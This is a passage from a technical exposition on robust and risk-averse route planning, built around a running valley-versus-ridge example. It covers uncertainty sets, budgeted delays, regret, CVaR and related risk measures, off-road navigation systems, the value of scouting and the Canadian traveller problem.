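The sets above are rectangular over states and actions, so the opponent may also pick separately for each action. An s-rectangular set is less cautious, because it can link the actions available in the same state. Suppose two tracks lead from a fork, each taking 4 hours when clear and 12 when blocked by rocks, and exactly one is blocked. If the opponent picks separately for each track, it blocks both, so the planner counts 12 hours for either and takes the 10-hour ridge. An s-rectangular set can require that one track is clear. A planner that chooses a track by coin toss then has an expected time of 8 hours, whichever track is blocked.

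The coin is essential because taking either track for certain has a worst case of 12 hours. Grand-Clément points out that a random choice can be hard to explain to the people who must carry it out, for example in healthcare. Ho and colleagues write that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better-performing policies, for example when the set comes from data. Their algorithms cover sets that limit the total deviation across all the actions in a state. They report solving these problems several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software does, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

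Neither kind of rectangular set suits a vehicle that will cross the same valley many times, because both let the floor vary within the range of 0.1 to 0.4 from trip to trip, while the real floor stays the same. In Grand-Clément's repeated fork, where the same branch always gives the reward, a rule that remembers the first reward does much better than one that forgets it. But remembering no longer improves the guarantee if the set also contains every mixture of the two possibilities. One mixture is a fork where each branch gives a reward half the time at random, so past rewards don't help predict the next one. Grand-Clément shows that memory never improves the guarantee for s-rectangular sets that contain all their mixtures. Planners usually choose such sets because they make the planning problem easier to solve.

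To score the frozen and thawed road correctly, the planner has to link different states, which can make the problem very hard. For general sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Grand-Clément's proof uses a map on which the traveller makes no decisions and receives a reward on each visit to the starting town. The opponent chooses the probabilities of moving along the roads, which must add up to 1 both for the roads out of each town and for the roads into it. To minimize the reward, the opponent has to keep the traveller away from the starting town for as long as possible. The best it could do is a tour that visits every town once before returning. A fast way to compute the lowest reward would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether such a tour exists, which is known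 to be an NP-hard problem.

This result leaves open whether there is an easy set between rectangular and fully general. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) looked for one in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* and found that working backwards is valid for every choice of rewards only if the set is rectangular. If the reward does not depend on the next state, some other sets also work, such as factor models, in which every transition probability is a mixture of a few underlying distributions. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the worst case over a factor model equals the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the planner gains nothing by using the factor model.

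A planner can also list a few complete models, such as "everything frozen" and "everything thawed", and add up each route's time under each model. This gives the correct score of 9 hours in the example. It works for a handful of routes, but on a large map even two models make the search hard. For example, a road might have five stages, each with a choice of two tracks. If the ground is frozen, the left-hand tracks cause delays of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 hours and the right-hand tracks cause none. If it has thawed, the right-hand tracks cause those delays and the left-hand tracks cause none. Whichever tracks the driver picks, the frozen delay and the thawed delay add up to 30 hours, so the worse of the two is at least 15. To reach 15, the driver has to split the five numbers into two groups with equal sums, here 3, 5 and 7 against 6 and 9. Splitting a long list of large numbers this way is also NP-hard.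 If the delays are small whole numbers and there are only a few models, a program can still solve the problem by storing the running total under each model as part of the state.

### A budget for how much can go wrong

Some linked sets are easy to handle when the planner is choosing a fixed route. Bertsimas and Sim proposed the best-known one in 2003. Each leg $j$ has a normal time $\hat c_j$ and a largest possible delay $d_j$, and a budget $\Gamma$ limits how many legs can suffer their full delay on the same trip. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, writes the set as

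$$c_j = \hat c_j + d_j z_j, \qquad 0 \le z_j \le 1, \qquad \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the worst case for a route is its normal time plus its $\Gamma$ largest possible delays. Suppose the valley has three 2-hour legs, each of which could take up to 3 hours longer. Its worst case is 6 hours at $\Gamma = 0$, 9 at $\Gamma = 1$, 12 at $\Gamma = 2$ and 15 at $\Gamma = 3$. The planner takes the valley at $\Gamma = 1$ and the 10-hour ridge at $\Gamma = 2$. The budget also gives the right score for the frozen and thawed road. Each of the two legs there takes at least 2 hours and can be delayed by up to 5 more, but the two are never delayed together, so $\Gamma = 1$ gives 9 hours.

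The planner can find the best route by solving a series of ordinary shortest-path problems. The sum of the $\Gamma$ largest delays on a route is the lowest value, over all $\theta \ge 0$, of $\Gamma\theta + \sum_j \max(d_j - \theta, 0)$. The best worst case over all routes is therefore

$$\min_{\theta \ge 0}\Big[\Gamma\theta + \min_{\text{routes}} \sum_{j} \big(\hat c_j + \max(d_j - \theta, 0)\big)\Big],$$

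and for each $\theta$ the inner part is an ordinary shortest-path problem with adjusted times. The planner only has to try $\theta = 0$ and the values of $d_j$ that occur on the map. In the example these are 0 and 3. At $\theta = 0$, the valley takes 15 hours and the ridge 10, so the result is 10. At $\theta = 3$, the valley takes its normal 6 hours plus a fixed charge of $3\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 1$ the total is 9, so the valley wins. With $\Gamma = 2$ it is 12, so the ridge wins. A map with 295 roads requires at most 296 of these calculations.

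The planner still has to choose $\Gamma$, and the right choice depends on whether the legs tend to be soft together. If each of the three valley legs has an independent 0.2 probability of being soft, two or more are soft on about 10 per cent of trips, and a planner using $\Gamma = 1$ exceeds its 9-hour limit on those trips. If the legs share the same soil, all three are soft with probability 0.2, so the planner exceeds the limit about twice as often, and each of those trips takes 15 hours. The planner cannot determine which case applies by counting the legs. If the vehicle can also change its route on the way, the planner must track how many legs have already turned out to be soft, because that determines how many of the remaining legs can be.

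### Worst-case regret

A planner can also compare each route with the best one for the conditions. Regret is the cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the best route in hindsight, and the worst-case regret of a route $x$ over a set $M$ of models is

$$R(x) = \max_{m \in M}\big[\text{cost}(x, m) - \min_{y}\,\text{cost}(y, m)\big].$$

If the valley floor is soft, the valley takes 20 hours and the ridge takes 10, so a driver who chose the valley has a regret of 10 hours. If the floor is firm, the valley takes 6 hours and the ridge still takes 10, so a driver who chose the ridge has a regret of 4 hours. Each road has zero regret in the other case. The worst-case regret is therefore 10 hours for the valley and 4 for the ridge, so the planner again takes the ridge.

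The two criteria lead to different routes if the ridge takes 14 hours. The ridge's worst-case time is still lower than the valley's 20 hours. But the valley's worst-case regret is now 6 hours, against 8 for the ridge, so a planner minimising worst-case regret takes the valley. Worst-case time doesn't account for the 8 hours that the ridge would waste if the valley were firm, because a firm valley is never the worst model.

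For a single route, worst-case regret is easy to compute if each road's time lies in its own interval. The worst model sets every road on the route to its longest time and every other road to its shortest. Adding an hour to a road on the route adds an hour to the trip and at most an hour to the best alternative, so the regret cannot fall. Reducing the time on any other road leaves the trip unchanged and never makes an alternative slower. The planner can therefore find the best alternative with one shortest-path search using the worst model's times.

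Choosing the route with the lowest worst-case regret is much harder. How much one stretch adds to the regret depends on which roads the best alternative shares with the rest of the route, so the planner cannot give each junction a single value and reuse it. With intervals, the problem is NP-hard, although finding the lowest worst-case time is easy because the planner can set every road to its longest time and find the shortest route. The five-stage road shows why minimizing regret is hard with two complete models. In either model, a driver who knew the conditions could avoid every delay, so regret equals the delay, and the planner again has to split the list of numbers into equal halves.

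A simple approximation is to set every road to the midpoint of its interval and take the shortest route. That route's worst-case regret is at most twice the lowest possible. The valley's midpoint is 13 hours, so the shortest route by midpoints is the ridge, which also has the lowest worst-case regret here.

### What robustness costs

Taking the ridge insures against soft ground. On average, the ridge takes 1.2 hours longer than the valley if the probability of soft ground is 0.2, but saves 1.6 hours if the probability is 0.4. The time lost or saved by always preparing for the worst depends on how often the true model is near the bad end of the set.

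We can work this out exactly for a planner that looks at ten comparable valleys. A nominal planner uses the observed share of soft floors and takes the valley if two or fewer are soft. A robust planner uses the upper end of the 95 per cent interval, which is about 31 per cent even if all ten floors are firm. That is above the 28.6 per cent threshold, so the robust planner always takes the ridge. It would need to see eleven floors, all firm, before it took the valley. The table gives each planner's average time over all the counts it might see.

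| True probability of soft ground | Nominal planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.2 | 9.2 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.3 | 10.1 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.4 | 10.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.5 | 10.2 hours | 10 hours |

The nominal planner loses at most about a quarter of an hour on average and can gain well over two hours. It does well because data from ten valleys usually lead it to avoid the valley ahead when the ground is bad. But some trips are still very slow, which the averages hide. At a true probability of 0.4, the nominal planner takes the valley about 17 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of those trips take 20 hours. A robust planner gives up possible time savings to avoid these 20-hour trips. All of these figures assume that the ten valleys resemble the one ahead.

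One way to make worst-case planning less conservative is to remove models that an expert finds implausible. Sturt gives the example of an emergency dispatcher during a flash flood, who does not know which roads are under water but is fairly sure that every route will be slower than usual. The dispatcher believes that even the best route in what Sturt calls the nominal problem, the one the planner would solve if it knew the true times, will take at least some time $\eta$. Sturt's method removes every model in which a faster route exists, then finds the worst case among the rest.

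Suppose road A normally takes 6 hours and could take up to 8 more, road B normally takes 7 and could take up to 4 more, and $\Gamma = 1$. The worst case is 14 hours for A and 11 for B, so the robust planner takes B. B takes 11 hours only if the whole budget of delay falls on it, which leaves A clear at 6 hours. If the dispatcher believes that no route will take less than 8 hours, then A must be at least 2 hours late. That uses up a quarter of the budget, so B can be at most 3 hours late, and its worst case falls to 10 hours. The strongest such belief that the set allows is that no route takes less than 9 hours and 20 minutes, which is then also B's worst case.

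Sturt proves that these two figures always match under the strongest possible belief, as long as finding a route's worst case is a convex problem, as it is with the budget set. A belief can therefore lower the guarantee by at most the difference between the ordinary robust value, here 11 hours, and the longest time that the best route in hindsight could take.

Sturt measured this difference on 20 random maps with 60 junctions and 295 roads. Normal times were proportional to distance, each road's largest delay was between zero and eight times its normal time, and $\Gamma$ was 3. There was a difference on 19 of the maps, where the ordinary robust value averaged 1.389 times the best guarantee that a belief could give. The weakest informative belief is that the best route will take slightly longer than it would with no delays. Six of the maps met a condition under which even this belief lowers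 the guarantee.

These figures compare guarantees, not actual travel times, so they do not measure how much later a robust planner arrives on average. The robust route often remained the best choice after Sturt added the belief. In those cases the dispatcher would use the same route but promise an earlier arrival.

Believing that a past choice was fairly good can also change the decision, as in Sturt's example of a shop choosing which products to stock. The best range it has tried earns \$21 per customer. No other range is certain to beat that, so a robust planner would keep it. One new range would earn at least \$20.50, about 2.4 per cent less. But if the manager's past choice was within 30 per cent of the best possible, the new range would earn at least \$22.10. Sturt leaves the choice to the people involved, because no one can tell from the data how good the manager's past choice was.

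## Limiting the worst outcomes with risk measures

A robust planner prepares for the worst model in its set, however unlikely that model is. A planner that uses the 0.2 probability of soft ground can instead average over firm and soft ground, but the valley's average of 8.8 hours doesn't show the one-in-five chance of a 20-hour trip. A risk measure can give the slow trips extra weight, though the planner still has to choose how much.

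### Exponential utility

Under exponential utility, each further hour counts for a fixed percentage more than the hour before. A route with uncertain cost $X$ gets the score

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big],$$

where $\theta$ sets the degree of caution. The logarithm and the division convert the result back into hours, so the ridge scores 10 for every $\theta$. The valley scores $6 + \frac{1}{\theta}\log(0.8 + 0.2\,e^{14\theta})$. This is close to 8.8 hours when $\theta$ is near zero, 9.1 at $\theta = 0.02$, 10.8 at 0.1 and 16.8 at 0.5, and it approaches 20 as $\theta$ grows. The planner switches to the ridge at a $\theta$ of about 0.065 per hour. At that value, an hour added to a 20-hour trip matters about 2.5 times as much as an hour added to a 6-hour trip, which is a comparison that the people waiting for the vehicle can judge.

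For small $\theta$, the score is roughly the average plus $\theta/2$ times the variance, so it resembles the penalty for doubt. But it avoids one of that penalty's faults. When four models predicted 9 hours for the valley and a fifth predicted 2, a penalty on the standard deviation made the planner choose the 10-hour ridge. With exponential utility, the planner would choose the valley, because a route's score can't exceed its longest predicted time, which here is 9 hours.

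Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought this rule to Markov decision processes in 1972. It suits them because $e^{\theta(x+y)} = e^{\theta x}e^{\theta y}$. The hours already spent multiply every remaining option by the same factor and leave their order unchanged, so the planner can forget them and work backwards as usual:

$$V(s) = \min_a\Big[\,c(s,a) + \frac{1}{\theta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\theta V(s')}\Big]$$

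However, the score can be infinite even when the average is modest. A stuck vehicle with a 10 per cent chance of getting free each hour takes 10 hours on average to get out. The chance of still being stuck falls by a tenth every hour, while the weight $e^{\theta X}$ grows by a factor of $e^\theta$. Once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.105, the weight grows faster than the chance shrinks. The score is then infinite for this rut and for any worse one, so the planner cannot rank them.

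### CVaR and chance constraints

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is at least 0.2, the worst share contains all the soft-ground trips and some firm ones, so the valley scores

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.2 \times 20 + (\alpha - 0.2) \times 6}{\alpha} = 6 + \frac{2.8}{\alpha}.$$

This score equals 10 hours at $\alpha = 0.7$, and the planner takes the ridge when $\alpha$ is lower. Below $\alpha = 0.2$, every trip in the worst share is on soft ground, so the score stays at 20 hours.

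Engineers who want safety often pick a small $\alpha$, such as 0.05. Here that gives the same answer as planning for the worst case, because the two differ only when the probability of the bad outcome is below $\alpha$. If soft ground had a probability of 0.01, CVaR at 0.05 would be 8.8 hours, and the vehicle would take the valley.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. The planner might allow at most a 10 per cent probability of taking more than 12 hours, then choose the route with the lowest average travel time among those that comply. The valley has a 20 per cent probability of exceeding 12 hours, so the vehicle takes the ridge. With a limit of 25 per cent, both roads would comply and the planner would choose the valley.

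People with a deadline find this rule easy to understand, but it ignores how late the late trips are. The valley fails the 10 per cent limit by the same margin whether soft ground means 13 hours or 13 days. Applying the limit to each region separately also doesn't keep the whole trip within that limit. *Efficient motion planning for problems lacking optimal substructure* (Salzman, Hou and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a common approach that accepts a path if its risk in each region stays below a threshold. A path through two valleys, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of a long delay, would pass a 10 per cent threshold in both, yet about 15 per cent of trips would have at least one long delay.

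### Risk measures as worst cases

CVaR is also a form of robust planning. Grand-Clément gives the result for rewards. For costs, it reads

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{P'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[X] \;:\; P'(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha}\ \text{for every outcome } \omega\Big\}.$$

An imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. As with probability intervals, the opponent raises the probabilities of the worst outcomes first, so the resulting expected value is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes.

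| $\alpha$ | Largest probability of soft ground | Valley's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8.8 hours |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 10 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 11.6 hours |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20 hours |

At $\alpha = 0.7$, the probability of soft ground reaches $0.2/0.7 = 0.286$, the value at which the robust planner switched roads. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it reaches 0.4, the top of the range in the robust example, and the score is again 11.6 hours.

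A planner can use this match to choose $\alpha$ from data. If two floors in ten have been soft, the upper end of the confidence interval is 56 per cent, and CVaR allows for that much soft ground at $\alpha = 0.36$. If 200 in 1,000 have been soft, an $\alpha$ of nearly 0.9 is enough. An $\alpha$ chosen this way reflects doubt about the 0.2, not a dislike of slow trips. A planner with both reasons for caution needs a smaller $\alpha$ than either would justify alone.

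For exponential utility, the opponent has no fixed limit but pays for every change it makes:

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \max_{P'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[X] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\text{KL}(P',P)\Big\}$$

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy. At $\theta = 0.065$, the opponent does best by raising the probability of soft ground from 0.2 to 0.38. That brings the expected time to 11.36 hours, but the penalty for the change subtracts 1.36 hours, so the valley scores 10, the same as the ridge. A larger $\theta$ reduces the penalty for a given change and makes the planner more cautious.

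The entropic value at risk (EVaR) limits the divergence to $\log(1/\alpha)$ instead of penalizing it. It is stricter than CVaR at the same level. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the valley's EVaR is about 14.2 hours, compared with a CVaR of 10 hours.

None of these formulas can account for soft ground if the nominal model gives it zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler uncertainty sets have the same limitation.

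### Plans that look wrong halfway

On a trip with several stages, a planner using CVaR can later choose a different route from the one it first planned. Suppose the vehicle must first cross a river, which has a 0.5 probability of being high and causing a 20-hour wait. After crossing, the vehicle reaches the fork between valley and ridge. The planner minimizes CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ for the whole trip.

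Every high-river trip takes at least 26 hours and every low-river trip takes at most 20, so the high-river trips are the worst half of all trips, and the planner should keep their average time low. That average is 28.8 hours through the valley and 30 over the ridge, so the plan is to take the valley after a high river. But once the vehicle has waited its 20 hours and reached the fork, a planner that applies the same rule to the remaining time compares the average of the worst half of the times from there. That average is 11.6 hours for the valley and 10 for the ridge, so the planner chooses the ridge.

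A rule is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start still looks best later. Minimising the average is time-consistent, and so is exponential utility with a fixed $\theta$ when the planner doesn't discount later costs, but CVaR is not.

Describing CVaR in terms of an opponent explains the reversal. Yinlam Chow and colleagues showed in 2015 that the CVaR of a sequential problem equals the worst expected cost when an opponent can alter the transition probabilities at every step, within a budget for the whole trip. Grand-Clément's derivation starts from the fact that a trip's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. The opponent may multiply the probability of each complete trip by at most $1/\alpha$, so the product of the factors it applies at each step can't exceed $1/\alpha$. In the example the budget is 2, and the opponent uses all of it at the river by raising the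 probability of high water from 0.5 to 1. This leaves nothing for the valley, so after a high river the original plan uses the plain average.

This also means the opponent's choices at one state limit its choices at others, so the uncertainty set isn't rectangular and the planner can't take the worst case at each junction separately.

### A popular algorithm that fails

Chow and colleagues proposed avoiding this by adding the current risk level to the state. If the opponent multiplies the probability of a transition to state $s'$ by $\xi(s')$, a vehicle that reaches $s'$ continues at level $\alpha\,\xi(s')$. In the example, the level goes from 0.5 to 1 after a high river. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can divide that range into a fine grid and work backwards. Many later papers adopted the method.

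*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is. In the paper's counterexample, a coin toss sends the decision-maker to one of two rooms. One room pays 10. The other offers a choice between nothing and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The aim is to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes. Refusing the gamble gives 0 and accepting it gives −14, so the best possible value is 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

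The error comes from the order of moves. In the real problem, the decision-maker first commits to a policy, and the opponent then picks the probabilities that hurt it most. If the policy is to refuse the gamble, the opponent sends the decision-maker to the gambling room every time. In the algorithm, the decision-maker chooses an action after the opponent has fixed the risk levels. The opponent can't send them to the gambling room every time, because they would then accept the gamble and average 40. The opponent's best compromise is to send them there 60 per cent of the time, which yields the 4. At the resulting risk level, accepting and refusing the gamble tie, so the calculation does not favour refusing it.

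The method does give the right value for a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for eight years. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar method works for value at risk, the percentile used in a chance constraint. In that case, the actions and the division of the risk level are both chosen to maximize the value, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter.

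Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, look for the cause in how the algorithm evaluates policies that do depend on the risk level. They show that the algorithm's value for such a policy can exceed its true CVaR but never falls below it, so any error is optimistic. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level that someone wants to use.

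### Methods that do work

An older approach uses another formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_z\Big[\,z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - z,\,0)\big]\Big]$$

For the valley at $\alpha = 0.7$, the best $z$ is 6 hours, and the formula gives $6 + 0.2 \times 14/0.7 = 10$. For a fixed $z$, minimising the expected time beyond $z$ is an ordinary planning problem if the state includes the hours used so far. The planner solves this problem for different values of $z$. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not invalidate this method. The drawback is a larger planning problem, because the planner needs a value for every combination of place and elapsed time.

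Adding information to the state can also make shortest-path search work in problems without randomness. Salzman and colleagues consider a robot whose penalty rises sharply with the length of each unbroken stay in a risk zone. In one of their examples, the best path to a point inside the zone has a cost of about 4.0, compared with 4.7 for a path that enters the zone later. For a goal further on, however, the later entry is better, at about 6.5 against 6.9. An ordinary shortest-path search would miss this route because it would have discarded the later entry at the first point. Their algorithm keeps the best path for each point of entry, and the search remains efficient if there are few such points.

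If consistency matters more, a planner can apply CVaR again at every step, treating the CVaR of the remaining trip as the time it will take. With this nested version, the planner never reverses its plan, and the uncertainty set is rectangular. But the nested score is not the average over the worst share of trips, and it can be much more cautious. Suppose a valley has three legs, each independently soft with probability 0.2, and the trip takes 14 hours longer if all three are soft. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the CVaR of the whole trip is 12.4 hours and the nested score is 15.3. The nested rule gives the opponent a new budget for each leg, so it would reject this valley in favour of a road that always takes 14 hours.

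*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) offers a simpler solution for trips that end on arrival and have no discounting. It proves that a stationary policy, which fixes one action per state, is enough under EVaR and under exponential utility, which it calls the entropic risk measure (ERM). The result holds for rewards of either sign, and the paper gives algorithms for finding the policy. EVaR is manageable because it is the best value of an exponential-utility problem over all $\theta$, with a penalty of $\log(1/\alpha)/\theta$ included. This is a good reason to prefer these measures to CVaR when a planner needs a stationary policy on a large map, although $\theta$ is harder to explain than "the worst 10 per cent of trips".

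### Which uncertainty goes into the distribution

The distribution used so far includes soft ground, but a model fitted only to firm ground might predict a bell curve centred on 6 hours with a standard deviation of ten minutes. Even at $\alpha = 0.05$, the valley's CVaR would then be about 6 hours and 21 minutes. With exponential utility, $\theta$ would have to reach 288 per hour before the planner chose the ridge. Even a planner that was extremely cautious about delays from wind and stones would still drive into the mud, because the model leaves out soft ground.

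Even when the distribution includes soft ground, a planner that treats model uncertainty about a fixed floor as daily chance will underestimate the risk of repeated trips. For ten valley trips over the same unknown floor, the CVaR of the total time at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 200 hours. If softness varied independently from day to day, it would be about 113 hours, and the $\alpha$ at which the planner switches to ten ridge trips would fall from 0.7 to about 0.56.

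In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) separate chance within a model from uncertainty about which model is correct. The planner puts a probability on each possible model, averages over chance within each one, and applies the risk measure only across models. With CVaR, the planner judges a policy by its average result over the worst share of models. With a percentile, the planner looks for a policy that reaches a stated expected result with, say, 90 per cent confidence. Using only the worst model gives robust planning again.

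Most risk measures between the average and the worst case are hard to compute. Benyamine and colleagues study discounted problems and measures that depend only on the distribution of results. They prove that, under mild conditions, working backwards is valid for only three of these measures: the worst case, the best case and the average. This rules it out for CVaR across models. Even the average qualifies only under further conditions. Maximising the average over several models is NP-hard if the true model stays fixed, but easy if the model is redrawn at every step. With only two roads, the planner can avoid these difficulties by scoring each road under each model and taking the CVaR of each road's scores. On a large map, it has to enlarge the state, improve a policy by small adjustments, or use a nested measure.

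### Off-road navigation systems

Off-road vehicles use these measures on maps divided into small cells. A program predicts a distribution of penalties for crossing each cell, a risk measure reduces each distribution to one number, and the planner searches for a path with a low total penalty.

In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. A neural network trained on about four hours of expert driving fills in parts of the map that the sensors miss and predicts a cost distribution for each cell. The planner uses each cell's CVaR. It is more cautious at high speed and less cautious when progress is slow, to keep the vehicle from getting stuck.

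The test course was 1.4 kilometres long and partly covered in snow. Without CVaR, the vehicle averaged 4.79 metres per second and had two collisions, both of which required the safety operator to step in. With CVaR alone, it averaged 4.49 metres per second, about 6 per cent slower, and had no collisions and one intervention. The 80 per cent reduction in navigation errors and 5 per cent increase in speed reported in the work's summary are for CVaR combined with map-filling. The results seem to come from one run per method, so two collisions against none is weak evidence that CVaR prevents collisions.

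Encouragingly, the version with CVaR steered around traffic cones on the trail, although the training data contained none. The version without CVaR drove into them. The difference apparently arose because the network spread its prediction for the cones over many possible costs. But the network produces a single distribution, with no separate estimate of model uncertainty, and nothing in its training ensures that this distribution widens on unfamiliar ground. It could, for example, predict a narrow range of costs for a smooth crust over mud. Triest and colleagues call their treatment of uncertainty rudimentary and expect that a more principled one may work better in unfamiliar conditions. They also cite earlier systems that built the distribution from disagreement within an ensemble and then took its CVaR. Those systems do account for model uncertainty, but they have the weaknesses of ensembles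 described earlier.

Adding up each cell's CVaR also overstates the risk of a path whose cells are independent, just as adding up standard deviations does. For the valley with three independent legs, the legs' CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.3$ add up to 15.3 hours, while the CVaR of the whole path is 12.4 hours.

Two other systems from 2026 account for model uncertainty by adding a penalty to the cost instead of using CVaR. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to laser measurements of the ground and samples many surfaces consistent with them. It calculates slope, roughness and step height on each surface, which gives a distribution of costs. The average surface alone would hide the danger near a cliff edge that blocks the sensor's view, because many possible drops may average out to gentle ground. The planner then uses the mean cost plus 1.645 standard deviations, which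 is the 95th percentile if the costs are normally distributed.

They tested this with a simulated robot near a partly hidden cliff, with ten trials per setting on each of two routes.

| Cost used by the planner | Successes, easier route | Successes, harder route |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the average surface | 2 | 0 |
| Mean over many surfaces | 8 | 0 |
| Mean plus 0.842 standard deviations | 8 | 2 |
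| Mean plus 1.645 standard deviations | 9 | 9 |

On the harder route, the improvement from none to nine is far too large to be due to chance. On the easier route, averaging the cost over many surfaces produced most of the gain, before the planner added any caution. On a simulated mountain where the sensors had a clear view, all four versions reached the goal every time.

*Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (Manoharan, Mundane and colleagues, 2026) deals with ground hidden behind ridges and rocks. The planner estimates how much the hidden surface could change the vehicle's tilt and the position of each wheel, so it penalises a small blind spot under a wheel more than a large one off the path. It failed on 18.9 per cent of 180 simulated trips over six terrains, compared with 34.4 per cent without the uncertainty term. The comparison is fairly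 reliable because both versions attempted the same trips. The trials on real robots were demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

Both systems treat the shape of the ground as uncertain, but the valley's problem is what the ground is made of. Zuo and colleagues encountered this problem with a real robot that had to reach a goal behind a mound of loose soil. The robot drove around the mound in three trials. In another, it started too close to the mound, and the planner chose a route straight up because the slope was acceptable. A supervisor stopped the trial because loose soil gives the wheels little grip and the planner's cost function included only the shape of the surface.

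## Deciding whether to scout before committing

With a penalty for doubt, an uncertainty set or a risk measure, the planner chooses a road while it still doesn't know whether the valley floor is soft. It could instead spend an hour finding out. If the scout finds firm ground, the vehicle takes the valley in 6 hours, and otherwise it takes the ridge in 10. The expected driving time is then $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6.8$ hours. Without scouting, the best choice is the valley, at 8.8 hours. The difference of 2 hours is the value of information, the most that a planner minimising average time should pay for the answer. Scouting costs 1 hour, which brings the total to 7.8, so the planner should scout. (Other decision rules can put a different value on the same look.)

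In general, for actions $a$ and possible models $m$,

$$\text{value of information} = \min_a \mathbb{E}_m\big[\text{cost}(a,m)\big] - \mathbb{E}_m\big[\min_a \text{cost}(a,m)\big].$$

In the first term, the planner picks one action for all the models. In the second, it picks after learning which model is true. The value is never negative, because the planner can always ignore what it learns.

If the probability of soft ground is $p$, the information saves an expected $10p$ hours of travel when the planner would otherwise take the valley, and $4(1-p)$ hours when it would otherwise take the ridge. The saving peaks at about 2.9 hours when $p$ is 0.286, where the two roads have the same expected travel time. An hour of scouting is worthwhile for any $p$ between 0.10 and 0.75. A planner that uses the nominal model sets $p$ to zero and therefore never scouts.

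### When the scout can be wrong

Suppose the scout gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time on either kind of ground. The scout reports soft ground with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, and the vehicle then takes the ridge. On the other 74 per cent of trips it takes the valley, where there is still about a 3 per cent chance that the floor is soft. The expected driving time rises from 6.8 to 7.32 hours, and the value of the report falls to 1.48 hours.

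| Scout's accuracy | Probability of soft ground after a "soft" report | Value of the report | Total with 1 hour of scouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 hours | 7.80 hours |
| 90% | 69% | 1.48 hours | 8.32 hours |
| 80% | 50% | 0.96 hours | 8.84 hours |
| 70% | 37% | 0.44 hours | 9.36 hours |
| 60% | 27% | 0 | 9.80 hours |

Scouting is worthwhile only if the scout is at least about 81 per cent accurate. At 60 per cent accuracy, a report of soft ground raises the probability of soft ground only to 27 per cent, too low for the planner to switch roads. The report then has no value, because the vehicle would take the valley whatever the scout said.

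Missing soft ground adds 10 hours to a trip and a false alarm adds only 4, but firm floors are four times as common as soft ones. Each percentage point in the false alarm rate therefore adds 0.032 hours to the average trip, while each point in the rate of missed soft ground adds 0.020. This calculation doesn't help with the crust over mud, where a scout on foot reports firm ground every time.

Bnaya, Felner and Shimony (2009) based a planning method on the value of information. As Lee and Ornik describe it in *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (2026), the robot can inspect a distant road at a penalty, and does so if the expected saving in travel time is larger than the penalty.

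A planner that evaluates observations one at a time can miss those that are useful only together. Suppose a shortcut crosses two bridges, each independently open with probability 0.5. The shortcut takes 6 hours if both are open and 20 otherwise, while the ridge takes 10. If the planner learns only that the first bridge is open, the shortcut still has an expected time of 13 hours, so the planner takes the ridge and the observation saves no time. Checking both bridges reduces the expected travel time by 1 hour. MacDonald (2017), in *Robotic Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments via Active Sensing*, points out that the 2009 method makes decisions about single obstacles. MacDonald's planner assigns a probability to each possible map, so it can also use the fact that some obstacles tend to occur together. Finding the optimal combination of moving and observing is NP-hard in this setting.

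### The Canadian traveller problem

Sometimes nobody can scout from the fork, so the vehicle has to drive to a road to find out whether it is open. The Canadian traveller problem is a standard model of this situation. Each uncertain road has a known probability of being blocked and stays either open or blocked for the whole trip, but the traveller learns which only on reaching one end of the road. The task is to find the policy with the lowest expected travel time. The name comes from Canadian motorists who have to turn back because of snow, according to MIT News' *Researchers help robots navigate efficiently in uncertain environments*.

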